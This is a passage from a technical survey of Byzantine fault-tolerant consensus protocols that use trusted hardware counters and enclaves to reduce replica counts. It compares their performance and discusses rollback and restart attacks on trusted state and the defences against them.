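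A leader can build on proposals from an aborted view only if f+1 replicas confirm that they accepted its start. Otherwise, a faulty leader's improper proposals from that view could spread into later ones.

Fixed numbers also allow parallel processing. Hybster divides the order numbers among several processing units in each replica. Each unit has its own SGX enclave and counters. With three units, numbers 49, 50 and 51 might belong to units 0, 1 and 2. A faulty replica cannot use two enclaves to certify different requests for number 50, because the other replicas accept that number only from unit 1's enclave. Replicas still execute the requests in numerical order and fill any gaps with empty requests. During a view change, every unit sends its part of the report, and the other replicas ignore the report until all the parts have arrived.

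On four-core machines with f = 1, Hybster reached 1.04 million operations per second when it grouped requests and rotated the leader. Its single-unit version reached about 400,000, and a parallel version of PBFT that Behl and colleagues built on the same code reached 890,000. So most of Hybster's gain over its single-unit version came from parallel processing, which PBFT can also use. Behl and colleagues did not run MinBFT, but argued that even single-unit Hybster should be at least as fast as MinBFT.

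### FastBFT: combining votes with a shared secret

In MinBFT, every replica sends its COMMIT to every other replica, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of replicas. *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-Assisted Secret Sharing* introduces FastBFT, in which the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of replicas.

The leader's TEE prepares a random secret for each counter value and splits it into shares, one for each active replica. It also publishes a certified hash of the secret. A replica votes for a proposal by releasing its share. Anyone who sees the whole secret can compare it with the hash and conclude that every active replica voted, without checking their votes individually. The replicas form a tree, and each one combines the shares from the replicas below it before passing them up.

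FastBFT is safe for much the same reason as CheapBFT. The counter ties each secret to one proposal, and nobody can reconstruct the secret unless all f+1 active replicas take part. FastBFT also has the same weakness as CheapBFT. If one active replica fails to respond, it blocks the fast path and the replicas must switch to a slower method.

*Damysus* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for the number of messages each protocol sends in normal operation. For f = 10, the formulas give 1,953 messages for PBFT, 462 for MinBFT, 242 for CheapBFT and 65 for FastBFT. However, FastBFT sends its messages in five steps, compared with two for MinBFT. FastBFT's smaller message count is therefore most useful in large groups, where the number of messages limits throughput.

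### Damysus: remembering the last prepared block

MinBFT's approach does not carry over directly to HotStuff, which changes the leader in every view and passes all votes through that leader. Replicas in HotStuff agree on blocks of requests, each of which extends an earlier block. At the start of a view, they report their latest prepared block, meaning one they know a quorum has voted for. The leader chooses which block to extend and then runs three rounds of voting. A replica "locks" a block before executing it, which limits what the replica will accept from later leaders.

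Decouchant and colleagues show why adding a simple counter is not enough to run HotStuff with 2f+1 replicas. Suppose replica i is faulty and helps replica j, the leader of view 0, execute block b. Replica k is behind and has received no messages. Replica i then leads view 1 and receives reports from j and k, but it needs only one besides its own. It uses k's outdated report, proposes a conflicting block b′, and executes it with k.

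Replica k cannot detect this from the numbers on i's messages. It expects gaps in i's sequence because i sent its earlier votes only to j, so it cannot treat them as evidence of a fault. In MinBFT, gaps can be evidence of a fault because replicas send every message to all the others.

Damysus solves the problem with two trusted services in each replica:

- **The checker** stores the current view and phase, together with the hash and view number of the last block the replica prepared. It certifies at most one vote for each step. When a replica reports its last prepared block, the checker takes the answer from its own memory, so the replica cannot report an older one.
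- **The accumulator** runs at the leader. It takes reports from f+1 different replicas and certifies which of them contains the block from the highest view. It needs no lasting memory apart from its keys.

Before a replica can execute b, f+1 checkers must have stored it. Any later set of f+1 reports includes at least one from those checkers, and that report will name b or a later block. The accumulator prevents the leader from ignoring that report, and the other replicas accept only a proposal that extends the block the accumulator certified. In the example, i's own checker would have to report b. Replicas no longer need to lock blocks, so Damysus drops one of HotStuff's three voting rounds.

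Decouchant and colleagues tested Damysus on Amazon cloud machines with f between 1 and 40. Across four European regions, with 256 bytes of data per transaction, its throughput was on average 87.5% higher than HotStuff's and its latency 45% lower. Most of the improvement came from having fewer replicas. A version with only the checker, which needs 2f+1 replicas but keeps all three voting rounds, had 59.7% higher throughput than HotStuff. A version with only the accumulator, which keeps 3f+1 replicas but removes one voting round, had 19.3% higher throughput.

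These averages compare systems that tolerate the same number of faults. With 61 replicas each, Damysus tolerates 30 faults and HotStuff 20, but the difference in speed is smaller. In the same European test, Damysus had 9.9% higher throughput than HotStuff at that size. A variant that overlaps the processing of successive blocks had 11% lower throughput than the corresponding version of HotStuff. Across 11 regions worldwide, where each message step takes longer, Damysus had 52.3% higher throughput with 61 replicas.

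### Later protocols and how the results compare

In 2024 the same group followed Damysus with OneShot, in which the number of steps in a view depends on how the previous view ended. Achilles added a way for replicas to recover after a restart. Raftel, by Wen and colleagues, adapted the approach to systems in which only some replicas have trusted modules.

Other designs use trusted counters without reducing the number of replicas. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019) presents SACZyzzyva, a speculative protocol that needs only one active counter at a time, in the leader. The paper also proves that trusted components cannot increase fault tolerance unless more than two-thirds of the replicas have them, which agrees with the bound Wen and colleagues later gave. The FlexiTrust protocols also went back to 3f+1 replicas, in their case to gain speed.

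*DuoBFT* (2020) describes a protocol that can confirm a request under either fault model. Clients that trust the modules can accept the faster confirmation, while others can wait for one made without relying on the modules. The faster confirmation had 30% lower latency than existing protocols and took less than 200 milliseconds with replicas in different parts of the world.

The table leaves out the client's request and the replies when counting steps. "Active" replicas order requests in normal operation.

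| Protocol | Replicas | Steps between replicas | State in the module | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 3f+1 | 3 | No module | Baseline for MinBFT |
| MinBFT | 2f+1 | 2 | One counter, keys | 10% higher throughput than PBFT, but slower replies on a local network |
| MinZyzzyva | 2f+1 | 1 if all replicas answer | One counter, keys | About 30,000 operations per second |
| CheapBFT | 2f+1, of which f+1 active | 3, including updates to passive replicas | Counters, last number seen from each peer, shared key | Over 72,000 requests per second, 14% more than MinBFT |
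| Hybster | 2f+1 | 2 | A set of counters for each processing unit, shared key | 1.04 million operations per second, against 890,000 for parallel PBFT |
| FastBFT | 2f+1, of which f+1 active | 5 | Counter and data for generating secrets | 6f+5 messages per request |
| HotStuff | 3f+1 | 8 | No module | Baseline for Damysus |
| Damysus | 2f+1 | 6 | View and phase, last prepared block, keys | 87.5% higher throughput than HotStuff for the same f, across Europe |

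Figures from different test beds are not comparable. Hybster reached a million operations per second with 3.4 GHz processors, SGX enclaves and a rotating leader, while CheapBFT reached 72,000 with 2.3 GHz processors and a separate card for the counter. Damysus ran on small cloud machines hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. Only comparisons within one experiment show the effect of changing the protocol, and even those can include other differences, such as the unequal batch sizes in the MinBFT tests.

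## The cost in throughput, parallelism and waiting

Saving f machines is worthwhile only if the smaller group still answers its clients and keeps pace with a larger one. In *Dissecting BFT Consensus*, Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) showed how faulty replicas in existing 2f+1 protocols can keep a client from getting its answer. They also argued that trusted counters force replicas to handle requests one after another, which slows them down. They proposed returning to 3f+1 replicas and using a trusted module only at the leader. Bessani and colleagues, who include designers of several of the criticised protocols, replied in December 2023. They accepted that clients can be left waiting but considered this easy to fix, and they denied that the protocols are inherently sequential.

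### A request that executes but gets no answer

A client accepts a result once f+1 replicas have returned it. PBFT's quorums of 2f+1 contain at least f+1 correct replicas, whose replies can be enough for the client to accept the result. A quorum of f+1 may contain only one correct replica, so the replies from its correct members may not be enough.

Gupta and colleagues use MinBFT as their example. With f = 1, suppose r0 is a faulty leader and r1 and r2 are correct:

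1. A client sends request x. r0 proposes x to r1 only, and the network delays everything r1 sends to r2.
2. r1 has two votes, r0's and its own, so it executes x and replies. r0 stays silent. The client has one reply and needs two.
3. The client times out and sends x to all three replicas. r1 repeats its reply. r2 has seen no proposal for x, so it waits for the leader until its timer expires and then votes for a new one.
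4. A view change needs two votes. r1 has already executed x and has no reason to vote for one, and r0 does not vote either.
5. r1's delayed message reaches r2. Having voted to leave the view, r2 discards it.

The client now has to wait at least until the next checkpoint for r2 to catch up, and possibly longer, because f+1 replicas can complete a checkpoint without r2.

Step 5 does not quite match MinBFT as Veronese and colleagues describe it. In their version, a replica keeps accepting messages from the old view until f+1 replicas have asked for a new leader. Only r2 has asked, so it should still process r1's message, execute x and reply. The client would then wait only as long as the network delays that message. The attack works as described against protocols in which a replica leaves the old view as soon as it asks for a new leader.

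Bessani and colleagues accept that clients can get stuck waiting for replies, but disagree about the cause. Schneider's definition of state machine replication requires every correct replica to process every request. Most practical protocols guarantee less, and let replicas that miss a request catch up later from a checkpoint. Any such protocol can therefore leave clients stuck if they must wait for n − f matching replies, with or without trusted modules. PBFT has this problem when it uses a shortcut for read requests, because clients then need 2f+1 matching replies.

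The two explanations are compatible. A quorum of q replicas guarantees only q − f correct replies, so if a client needs f+1 correct replies, q must be at least 2f+1. In a group of 2f+1 replicas, that quorum would be the whole group, and one silent replica could halt the service. Larger quorums therefore don't solve the problem, so the replicas that missed the decision have to learn of it some other way.

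### Forwarding decisions

Bessani and colleagues solve this by having each replica send any decision it reaches to the others, with f+1 certified COMMIT messages as proof. In the example, r1 would send r2 the two COMMITs for x, and r2 could then execute x and send the client its second reply.

Gupta and colleagues had considered this and expected the extra messages to reduce throughput significantly, especially when f is large. Bessani and colleagues give several reasons why the reduction should be modest. The messages don't have to pass through the leader, which is usually the bottleneck, and they need no new certificate from a module. One message can cover a batch of requests. A replica can also wait briefly before sending, and skip the message if it sees that the others have already decided.

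In a calculation for MinBFT with batches of 500 requests, which assumes that replicas never skip a message, forwarding adds 2% to the number of messages per request at f = 10 and 5% at f = 30. The effect on bandwidth is larger because each message carries f+1 signed COMMITs. For 256-byte requests, bandwidth rises by 10% at f = 10 and 89% at f = 30. For 1-kilobyte requests, it rises by 3% and 23%.

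Forwarding adds little data in small groups, but Gupta and colleagues' concern is justified for large groups with small requests. Threshold signatures, which combine many signatures into one of constant size, would remove most of the extra data.

Alternatively, the leader can execute the request first and propose the result along with it. The other replicas check the result before voting, so the client needs only one reply with f+1 signed COMMITs. Such a reply would not be enough in an ordinary protocol, where the votes settle only the order of the request and a faulty replica could attach a wrong result.

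### Why a counter puts votes in sequence

In PBFT, a replica that receives the proposal for slot 8 before the one for slot 7 can vote on slot 8 immediately and on slot 7 later. A replica in A2M-PBFT-EA cannot vote on slot 7 after slot 8, because its module never goes back to a lower number.

Gupta and colleagues also use MinBFT to illustrate this, although MinBFT's module numbers votes in whatever order the replica casts them. A MinBFT replica has to wait because it processes the leader's messages without gaps, not because of how the module numbers votes.

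If a service has to finish one batch of requests before it starts the next, its throughput cannot exceed

batch size / (number of phases × round-trip time).

A system that processes batches of 100 requests one at a time, with two phases per batch and a 50-millisecond round trip per phase, can handle at most 1,000 requests per second, however fast its machines are. Gupta and colleagues argue that a similar limit persists even with pipelining, in which replicas overlap the phases of successive batches.

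Bessani and colleagues reply that the limit applies to protocols like HotStuff and Damysus, where the leader sends a message and collects votes in every phase. In MinBFT, the leader can send proposals 47, 48 and 49 one after another without waiting for votes. The replicas must process them in that order, but the round-trip time does not limit how many the leader can send. Protocols with fixed numbers can do the same if each module has a separate counter for each phase, so that a proposal for slot 8 does not block a later vote for slot 7.

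Storing only the last number used keeps the module small but restricts it to certifying numbers in order. A module could instead record which numbers it has used within a limited window and certify the numbers in that window in any order. This would need more memory, and Bessani and colleagues knew of no detailed study of it.

The third technique, used in Hybster, is to run parallel processing units, each with its own trusted module. To get the full benefit, each module also needs its own enclave. In Hybster's tests, throughput fell noticeably when several modules shared an enclave, because threads from different units competed for access. With separate enclaves, the modules issued more than a million certificates per second on four processor cores. Gupta and colleagues object that each unit still works in sequence, but this matters little if a unit can have many proposals under way at once.

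Protocols with 2f+1 replicas are therefore not inherently sequential. Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Not eXactly Byzantine*, where they measured a pipelined MinBFT exceeding the supposed round-trip limit.

### How long one access takes

Even with pipelining, the leader needs at least one certificate for each batch, so a slow module limits the whole service. Access times vary by a factor of more than 100,000:

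| Module | Time per access | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| TPM security chip, running USIG | 797 milliseconds | Veronese and colleagues |
| TPM security chips, other measurements | 80 to 200 milliseconds | Gupta and colleagues, from earlier work |
| Smartcard, running TrInc | 129 to 230 milliseconds | Levin and colleagues |
| SGX persistent counter | 30 to 187 milliseconds | Gupta and colleagues, from earlier work |
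| ADAM-CS, a newer trusted counter | Under 10 milliseconds | Gupta and colleagues, from earlier work |
| Programmable card in CheapBFT | 57 microseconds | Kapitza and colleagues |
| TNIC network card | 23 microseconds | Giantsidi and colleagues |
| Counter in SGX enclave memory, in Hybster | Under 4 microseconds of one core's time | Calculated from the figure in Bessani and colleagues |

These times do not all cover the same work. Some include a signature and others a faster MAC, for example.

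The fastest option, a counter in enclave memory, loses its value when the enclave restarts. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a module that has lost its state can be made to equivocate. *Chimera* (2026) credits Achilles and Flexi-BFT, one of Gupta and colleagues' protocols, with identifying this problem in protocols that use small trusted modules. In *Pallas and Aegis*, Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a defence that keeps the number of replicas at twice the number of faults plus one, counting crashed modules as faults.

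### FlexiTrust: a module only at the leader

Gupta and colleagues' alternative, FlexiTrust, is a method for converting 2f+1 protocols into 3f+1 protocols that use trusted hardware less. Applied to MinBFT, it gives Flexi-BFT:

1. The leader's module raises its counter by one and binds the new value k to the client's request.
2. The leader sends the request and the module's attestation to all the other replicas.
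3. Each replica checks the attestation and sends everyone a PREPARE message, without using a module of its own.
4. A replica that has 2f+1 matching PREPAREs executes the request, once it has executed all those with lower numbers.

Any two quorums of 2f+1 share a correct replica, so followers' votes are safe without modules. Followers can vote on slots in any order. As in MinBFT, the leader's attestation also removes one of PBFT's three phases.

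Flexi-ZZ is the corresponding version of MinZyzzyva. Replicas execute a request as soon as the proposal arrives, and the client waits for matching replies from 2f+1 of the 3f+1 replicas. Flexi-ZZ can finish in one step even if f replicas don't reply, whereas MinZyzzyva needs a reply from every replica. When Gupta and colleagues disabled one non-leader replica, MinZyzzyva slowed down but Flexi-ZZ did not.

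However, a client that needs 2f+1 replies from 3f+1 replicas is again waiting for n − f replies, the condition under which Bessani and colleagues say clients can get stuck. Suppose a faulty leader in a group of four sends its proposal to only two of the three correct replicas. The client gets two of the three replies it needs. Only the third correct replica votes for a new leader, and the view change needs three votes. Flexi-BFT avoids this problem because its clients need only f+1 replies. The waiting problem depends on how many replies the client needs as well as on the size of the group, so it is not a clear argument for 3f+1 replicas in general.

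### The experiments behind the 185% figure

Gupta and colleagues implemented all the protocols on ResilientDB, an open-source platform for replicated databases. They used 16-core machines on Oracle's cloud and up to 80,000 clients, which read from and wrote to a database of 600,000 records. In most tests f was 8, so the 3f+1 protocols used 25 replicas and the others used 17. The counters were in SGX enclave memory, and every protocol used pipelining.

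FlexiTrust had up to 185% higher throughput than the slower 2f+1 protocols in the comparison. Flexi-BFT was up to 87% faster than MinBFT, and Flexi-ZZ was up to 77% faster than MinZyzzyva. PBFT, which uses no trusted hardware, was also faster than all the existing 2f+1 protocols. Flexi-BFT was up to 22% faster than PBFT, and Flexi-ZZ was up to 58% faster.

FlexiTrust also had higher throughput per replica. At f = 8, Flexi-ZZ processed 7,570 transactions per second per replica, compared with 5,329 for MinZyzzyva. At f = 32, the figures were 834 and 640.

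FlexiTrust's advantage in these tests came from combining parallel processing with fewer attestations. Without parallel processing, Flexi-BFT's throughput was 33% lower than MinZyzzyva's. Adding parallel processing to A2M-PBFT-EA raised its throughput by only 6%, because each replica still spent much of its time producing and checking attestations.

The advantage disappears if the module is slow. Gupta and colleagues simulated longer access times in a group of 97 replicas, where PBFT processed 40,000 transactions per second:

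| Time per access | Flexi-ZZ | MinZyzzyva | MinBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 87,000 | 49,000 | 39,000 |
| 2 milliseconds | 50,000 | 47,000 | 35,000 |
| 2.5 milliseconds | 40,000 | 40,000 | 34,000 |
| 10 milliseconds | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 milliseconds | 993 | 959 | 994 |

When accessing the trusted module takes 10 milliseconds or more, the three protocols perform almost equally, because the leader in each must access it at least once per batch and that access limits throughput. Using the module only at the leader increases throughput when the module is fast, but it does not make the SGX persistent counters and TPMs of the time practical. PBFT would have been several times faster than any of the three protocols using either of them.

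### Resources per decision

Bessani and colleagues argue that a well-built 2f+1 protocol should be faster than a similar one with f more replicas, because it does less work. They counted the resources each protocol uses for one decision when there are no faults. The figures in brackets are for f = 10.

| | PBFT | Flexi-BFT | MinBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 3f+1 (31) | 3f+1 (31) | 2f+1 (21) |
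| Messages the leader handles | About 6f (60) | About 3f (30) | About 2f (20) |
| Signatures created or checked by the busiest replica | 2f+1 (21) | 2f+1 (21) | f+1 (11) |
| Module accesses in sequence | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The counts leave out traffic with clients and assume that replicas use signatures instead of MACs. Flexi-BFT improves on MinBFT only in module accesses. In MinBFT, the other replicas use their modules after the leader has used its own, which adds delay to each decision. But with pipelining, they can do this while the leader prepares its next proposals, so Bessani and colleagues expect little effect on throughput.

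In a test that supports this, Gupta and colleagues added trusted counters and signed attestations to a version of PBFT with a single worker thread. Using them at the leader in all three phases cut throughput nearly in half. Using them at the other replicas as well made no further difference, because the leader was already the bottleneck.

Bessani and colleagues also doubt that the main experiments tested the protocols at full load. A Flexi-BFT leader sends each proposal to 3f other replicas instead of 2f, which takes 50% more bandwidth. FlexiTrust replicas also include the client's whole request in their replies, which PBFT and MinBFT replicas do not. Neither overhead is visible in the results, which suggests the network had spare capacity. Gupta and colleagues report that the processor threads in A2M-PBFT-EA were not fully busy. Their figures therefore show how their implementations performed,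 but do not establish the most a 2f+1 protocol can achieve.

More replicas can still help when they can divide the work. If results are large, one replica can send the full result while the others send only a hash, so a larger group can spread the full replies across more machines. Some systems have only f+1 replicas execute each request and choose different replicas for different requests. In theory, this can raise execution throughput by a factor of up to (3f+1)/(f+1) in a group of 3f+1. Bessani and colleagues concede both cases, but neither depends on trusted modules.

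Bessani and colleagues also object to gaps in FlexiTrust's description of how replicas agree on the leader's current counter and how the view change works. Gupta and colleagues say that Flexi-BFT's view change is identical to PBFT's, but PBFT's was designed for a protocol with three phases and Flexi-BFT has two. In Flexi-BFT, replicas also report proposals that no quorum has yet supported, and the description does not explain how the new leader should treat them. The new leader also does not appear to use its module to certify the message that starts the view, so it could send different versions to different replicas. Bessani and colleagues do not claim to have proved the protocols unsafe, only that the published description is too incomplete to settle the question.

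### Later measurements

Leinweber and Hartenstein tested no 3f+1 protocol, so their results are evidence about parallelism but don't show which group size is faster. Wen and colleagues compared both sizes, and in their tests Achilles with 2f+1 replicas was faster than Chained-Raftel with 3f+1.

Xie, Kang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Fides* and built a parallel protocol with 2f+1 replicas. The paper shares a co-author, Mohammad Sadoghi, with Gupta's paper and uses the same ResilientDB platform. In Fides, every replica proposes a block of transactions in each round, and each block refers to at least f+1 blocks from the round before. A trusted counter limits each replica to one valid block per round. The replicas later work out a common order from these references without sending further votes.

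With replicas in four countries and f = 20, Fides had about 35% higher throughput than Shoal++ and Mysticeti, the closest 3f+1 protocols. Those tests simulated SGX because some regions did not offer it. In separate tests with artificial network delays, real and simulated SGX performed almost identically. Within one data centre, Fides reached about 746,000 transactions per second at f = 20, while its competitors reached between 80,000 and 681,000.

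Xie and colleagues also measured what each trusted component contributed at f = 10. Adding only the counter raised throughput by 167% and cut latency by 54% compared with a version of Fides that used no trusted components. The counter lets a replica distribute its block in one step instead of several rounds of messages.

These results contradict the view that 2f+1 replicas rule out high throughput, but they partly support Gupta and colleagues' criticism of earlier designs. Damysus and Achilles, which send everything through one leader, were much slower than Fides and the best parallel 3f+1 protocols in the wide-area tests. Xie and colleagues did not test Flexi-BFT or Flexi-ZZ, so these results don't show how the designs compare with FlexiTrust.

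Smaller quorums also created a waiting problem in Fides. When each block refers to only f+1 earlier ones, two sets of references may have just one correct replica in common. An attacker who controls message delays can hold back that replica's blocks, and the two-round rule that earlier protocols used to finalise blocks might then never succeed. A three-round rule does succeed, but its worst-case average is 3(2f+1)/2 rounds, or 31.5 when f = 10. Fides uses a four-round rule, which lowers the worst-case average to 4(2f+1)/(f+1) rounds, or about 7.6 when f = 10 and below eight for any f.

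## Rollback and restart attacks on trusted state

The fastest trusted counters are kept in enclave memory, which is lost when the enclave stops. To survive a restart, an enclave has to save its state on the host's disk. TEEs support this through sealing, in which the enclave encrypts its state with a key that only the same program on the same processor can obtain, and the host stores the resulting file. After a restart, the enclave can check that it wrote the file and that nobody has altered it, but not that the file is the newest version, because every older version passes the same test.

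In a rollback attack, the host gives the enclave an old file. In a forking attack, the host runs several copies of the enclave at once. Remote attestation detects neither attack, because the loaded code is correct in both cases. The enclave lacks state continuity, the guarantee that it resumes from exactly the state in which it stopped.

### One counter value, two messages

Consider three replicas running a protocol like MinBFT, with f = 1. The leader r0 is faulty, r1 and r2 are correct, and r0's counter is at 46. The module on r0 seals its state after every change but has no other protection against rollback.

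1. r0's host keeps a copy of the sealed file that contains the value 46.
2. Client a sends request x. The module certifies x as 47, and r0 sends the certificate only to r1. The network delays all messages between r1 and r2.
3. r1 has already processed message 46, so it accepts 47. It counts r0's vote and its own, executes x and replies. r0 sends a matching reply, so client a accepts the result.
4. r0's host stops the module, restarts it and supplies the old file. The counter stands at 46 again.
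5. Client b sends request y. The module certifies y as 47, and r0 sends this certificate only to r2.
6. r2 also accepts 47. It counts two votes, executes y and replies, and r0 again supplies the second reply.

r1 and r2 have now executed different requests at the same place in the order. When the delayed messages arrive, the two certificates numbered 47 will expose r0, but both clients have already accepted their results. The check for gaps does not help, because neither replica saw one. The two quorums share only r0, which has cast a valid vote in each.

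Decentralized Thoughts proves more generally that, under partial synchrony, agreement is impossible with 3f or fewer replicas even if the attacker can only block a faulty replica's messages and reset its enclave to the initial state. The same bound holds for Byzantine faults. With three replicas A, B and C, of which B is faulty, the attacker starts B with input 1 and lets it talk only to A, then resets B, gives it input 0 and lets it talk only to C. In a replicated service, the two inputs can come from two clients with different requests.

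### Raising the counter and saving the state

One defence is a hardware counter that keeps its value without power and cannot be reset by the host. The module writes the counter's value into each sealed file, and after a restart it accepts a file only if its value matches the counter. However, incrementing the counter and saving the file are separate steps, and the machine may stop between them.

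Suppose the counter stands at 46 and the module is about to record a vote for x. If the module raises the counter to 47 and power fails before it writes the new file, the newest file still contains 46. A rollback would leave the same mismatch. Because the module cannot distinguish the two cases, it must refuse to resume even after a power failure on a correct replica.

If the module saves the file before raising the counter, an attacker who controls the host can create two valid files with the same label. With the counter at 46, the module saves a file that records x and labels it 47, but the host stops the module before the counter rises. On restart, the module accepts the older file labelled 46 because it still matches the counter. The host then gives the module y, and the module saves a second file labelled 47. Once the counter reaches 47, both files match it, and the host can load either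 one.

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways around this dilemma. Some schemes modify the hardware, while others replay the interrupted operation after a crash, which works only if the operation always gives the same result. A counter also cannot restore lost state, so if the newest file is missing, the module can detect that its state is old but cannot recover the current state.

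Hardware counters are also slow. *Chimera* cites about 97 milliseconds to increment a TPM counter and 35 to read it. Manufacturers deliberately slow these counters to prevent an attacker from incrementing one until it wraps around to its starting value. The counters also support only a limited number of writes, and each is tied to one machine, which makes it hard to move a service to another.

Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues (2023), in *RR*, conclude that such counters suit modules that shut down rarely and in an orderly way, but not databases that change constantly and may crash at any time. Bessani and colleagues are more optimistic, because replicas can group many requests under one counter update, and the counter's delay matters less when replicas are far apart and network delays are long. A commercial version of a card like CheapBFT's could also include fast memory that survives power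 loss. The TPM-based version of MinBFT already resists the attack on r0, because the chip keeps its counter value through a restart.

### Counters kept by other machines

*ROTE* (2017) observes that a single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, but that several can help each other. Enclaves on other machines store a module's latest counter value, and the module retrieves it from them after a restart. ROTE and a later system, Narrator, update the value in two broadcast phases. Nimble instead keeps a ledger that a group of machines replicates with a crash-tolerant protocol. According to *Chimera*, software counters of this kind usually add one or two rounds of communication to each update. If each round is a 40-millisecond round trip, two rounds take 80 milliseconds, which is hardly faster than a TPM.

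The group that keeps the counter also needs its own fault threshold. ROTE uses f + 2u + 1 servers to stay safe with f malicious servers and keep working with u unresponsive ones. Malicious servers can also refuse to respond, so if u were smaller than f, they could stop the counter and every protocol that depends on it. ROTE therefore needs u to be at least f, which requires at least 3f + 1 servers. A service that uses trusted modules to run on three replicas instead of four would then need four machines to protect its counters. Decentralized Thoughts concludes that ROTE does not get around the impossibility result.

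An operator could use a separate group of machines to keep counters for many services, so that the services share the overhead. Each service would then depend on machines outside its own set of replicas. Bessani and colleagues object that this only moves the problem elsewhere.

LCM, built by Brandenburger and colleagues, instead uses the clients' memory to detect rollbacks of a service that runs in an enclave on one server. Each client remembers the number and hash of its last operation and sends both with its next request. The enclave halts if they do not match its own record for that client.

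Suppose client a has completed operation 12 and the host then rolls the enclave back to operation 10. Client a's next request exposes the attack, but client b, whose last operation was number 9, does not detect it. The host can keep serving a and b from separate copies of the enclave, but it cannot later merge their histories without one of them detecting it. The enclave also reports to clients which operations a majority of them have seen, so clients cut off from the majority can suspect an attack when their own operations stop being reported as seen by a majority.

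LCM assumes that all clients are correct and trust each other. A key-value store protected by LCM reached 72% to 98% of the throughput of the same store in SGX without LCM. LCM detects rollback but does not prevent it, so in the three-replica example r1 and r2 would already have executed different requests before the rollback was detected.

### Treating a restart as a fault

Hybster avoids the freshness problem by never saving its trusted state. During setup, an administrator attests each module and sends it the secret key for certifying messages. The key and the counter exist only in enclave memory. If r0's host restarts the module, the new instance has no key and cannot certify y, so r2 never executes it. If more than f modules stop, the service halts but the correct replicas do not diverge.

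Decentralized Thoughts describes a similar approach in which each module creates a new key whenever it starts, and all replicas and clients agree on a list of valid keys. A restarted module is a new participant that the others must agree to admit, which they can do as long as at least f+1 modules have not restarted. The approach assumes that the processor protects a running enclave's memory against rollback, so an attacker can only force a complete restart.

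Under Hybster's rule, even a reboot for a security update counts as a fault. Bessani and colleagues suggest that, before a planned reboot, the administrator could pause the module and take a snapshot that includes its counter, then attest the new enclave and install the snapshot after the reboot. The administrator then has to guarantee that the snapshot is the latest one, because installing an old one would roll the module back. This is reasonable if one trusted organisation runs all the replicas, but weaker if each company administers its own replica and might cheat.

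Unplanned crashes are harder to handle because the operator has to remove the affected replica and add a new one, and Hybster would need an additional mechanism for this. If a power cut stops more than f modules, the service stays down even after every machine has restarted. Bessani and colleagues reply that critical data centres have backup power, and that ordinary Byzantine protocols also need extra mechanisms to survive a complete outage.

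Pallas, a protocol by Decouchant and colleagues, readmits restarted modules automatically. A restarted module generates a random number to identify itself, and its replica asks to rejoin. The other replicas vote on this request as they would on a client's transaction. Approved modules become active together at the start of the next session, which is a fixed series of views. If they became active immediately, some replicas might count the new module's votes while others still counted the old one's, and a single replica could vote twice.

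Pallas tolerates f Byzantine replicas and u crashed modules at the same time with 2(f+u)+1 replicas. With one of each, it needs five replicas, whereas PBFT needs seven to tolerate any two faults. If more than u modules crash at once, the replicas can choose a new set through a recovery procedure that does not use trusted hardware but requires f ≤ u. In tests on Amazon's cloud, Pallas had up to 41% higher throughput and 29% lower latency than existing protocols.

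### Counting restarts and rollbacks separately

Dinis and colleagues run the whole replica inside a TEE, so it can crash or restart with old state but cannot otherwise misbehave. A replica detects a restart because its start-up code runs. It then marks its replies as suspicious until it has compared its state with that of other replicas and fetched anything it lacks.

Their restart-rollback model uses three quantities. F is the largest number of replicas that may be unreachable at once, and M is the largest number that may suffer a rollback. The third, s, is the number of suspicious replies to a particular request, so it changes while the system runs. The smallest workable sizes are:

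replicas = max(M, F) + F + 1

write quorum = max(M, F) + 1

read quorum = F + min(s, M) + 1

With F = 2 and M = 4, the system has seven replicas and a write must reach five. If no reply is suspicious, a read needs three replies, at least one of which comes from a replica that stored the write. If three replies are suspicious, the read needs six. At least four of those six replicas stored the write and at most three can have lost it, so at least one still has the current value. An operation that both reads and changes the state, such as assigning a request to a slot, needs the larger of the read and write quorums.

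With F = M = 1, the formulas give three replicas. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which rules out only protocols that guarantee both agreement and progress. In the attack on A, B and C, B's reply to C would be suspicious after the restart, so C would need three replies and would have to wait for A. The replicas would remain consistent, but C could not make progress in the meantime. Dinis and colleagues accept that some operations will stall when restarts coincide with unreachable replicas.

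The administrator has to choose M in advance. Dinis and colleagues suggest setting it to at least the number of replicas in the largest administrative domain, because one malicious administrator could roll back every replica in a domain together. If more than M replicas are rolled back, a read can miss a completed write.

Adapting an implementation of Paxos, a standard crash-tolerant protocol, required changing 24 lines of code and adding 28. With F = M = 2, the adapted version processed about 65,000 updates per second, the same as ordinary Paxos, while PBFT processed 20,000. No replicas restarted during this comparison. In separate tests, operations slowed as the number of recently restarted replicas grew.

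### Running a crash-tolerant protocol inside enclaves

Engraft (2022) runs Raft, another crash-tolerant protocol, inside enclaves. A malicious host cannot change what the protocol does, so Raft's 2f+1 replicas should be enough, but the host can still roll back the votes that its replica saves to disk. Raft divides time into epochs and relies on each replica to vote for at most one leader per epoch. If a host restores a file from before a vote, its replica can vote again, and two leaders may win the same epoch.

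Engraft protects this state with counters kept by a group of machines. Moving Raft into TEEs unchanged also creates other safety and liveness problems, so Engraft encrypts files and network traffic and detects malicious leaders. Its trusted code includes an entire replication protocol, which is much harder to verify than a counter.

In Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which also runs Raft in enclaves, a restarted replica joins as a new member. This adds no work in normal operation, but the replica must copy the whole state from the other replicas.

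Achilles (2025) lets a restarted module recover with help from its peers. When *Chimera* applies this approach to Raft, the peers can supply the request log, but they do not reliably have a record of the restarted replica's votes. The replica therefore does not participate for two epochs, to avoid voting twice. An epoch normally lasts until the leader changes, so the wait can range from tens of seconds to days.

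In Chimera (2026), replicas recover the log with help from their peers, as in Achilles. For the current epoch and vote, which change rarely, each replica uses a trusted counter whose value always equals the epoch number. The replica raises the counter before saving the new epoch and vote.

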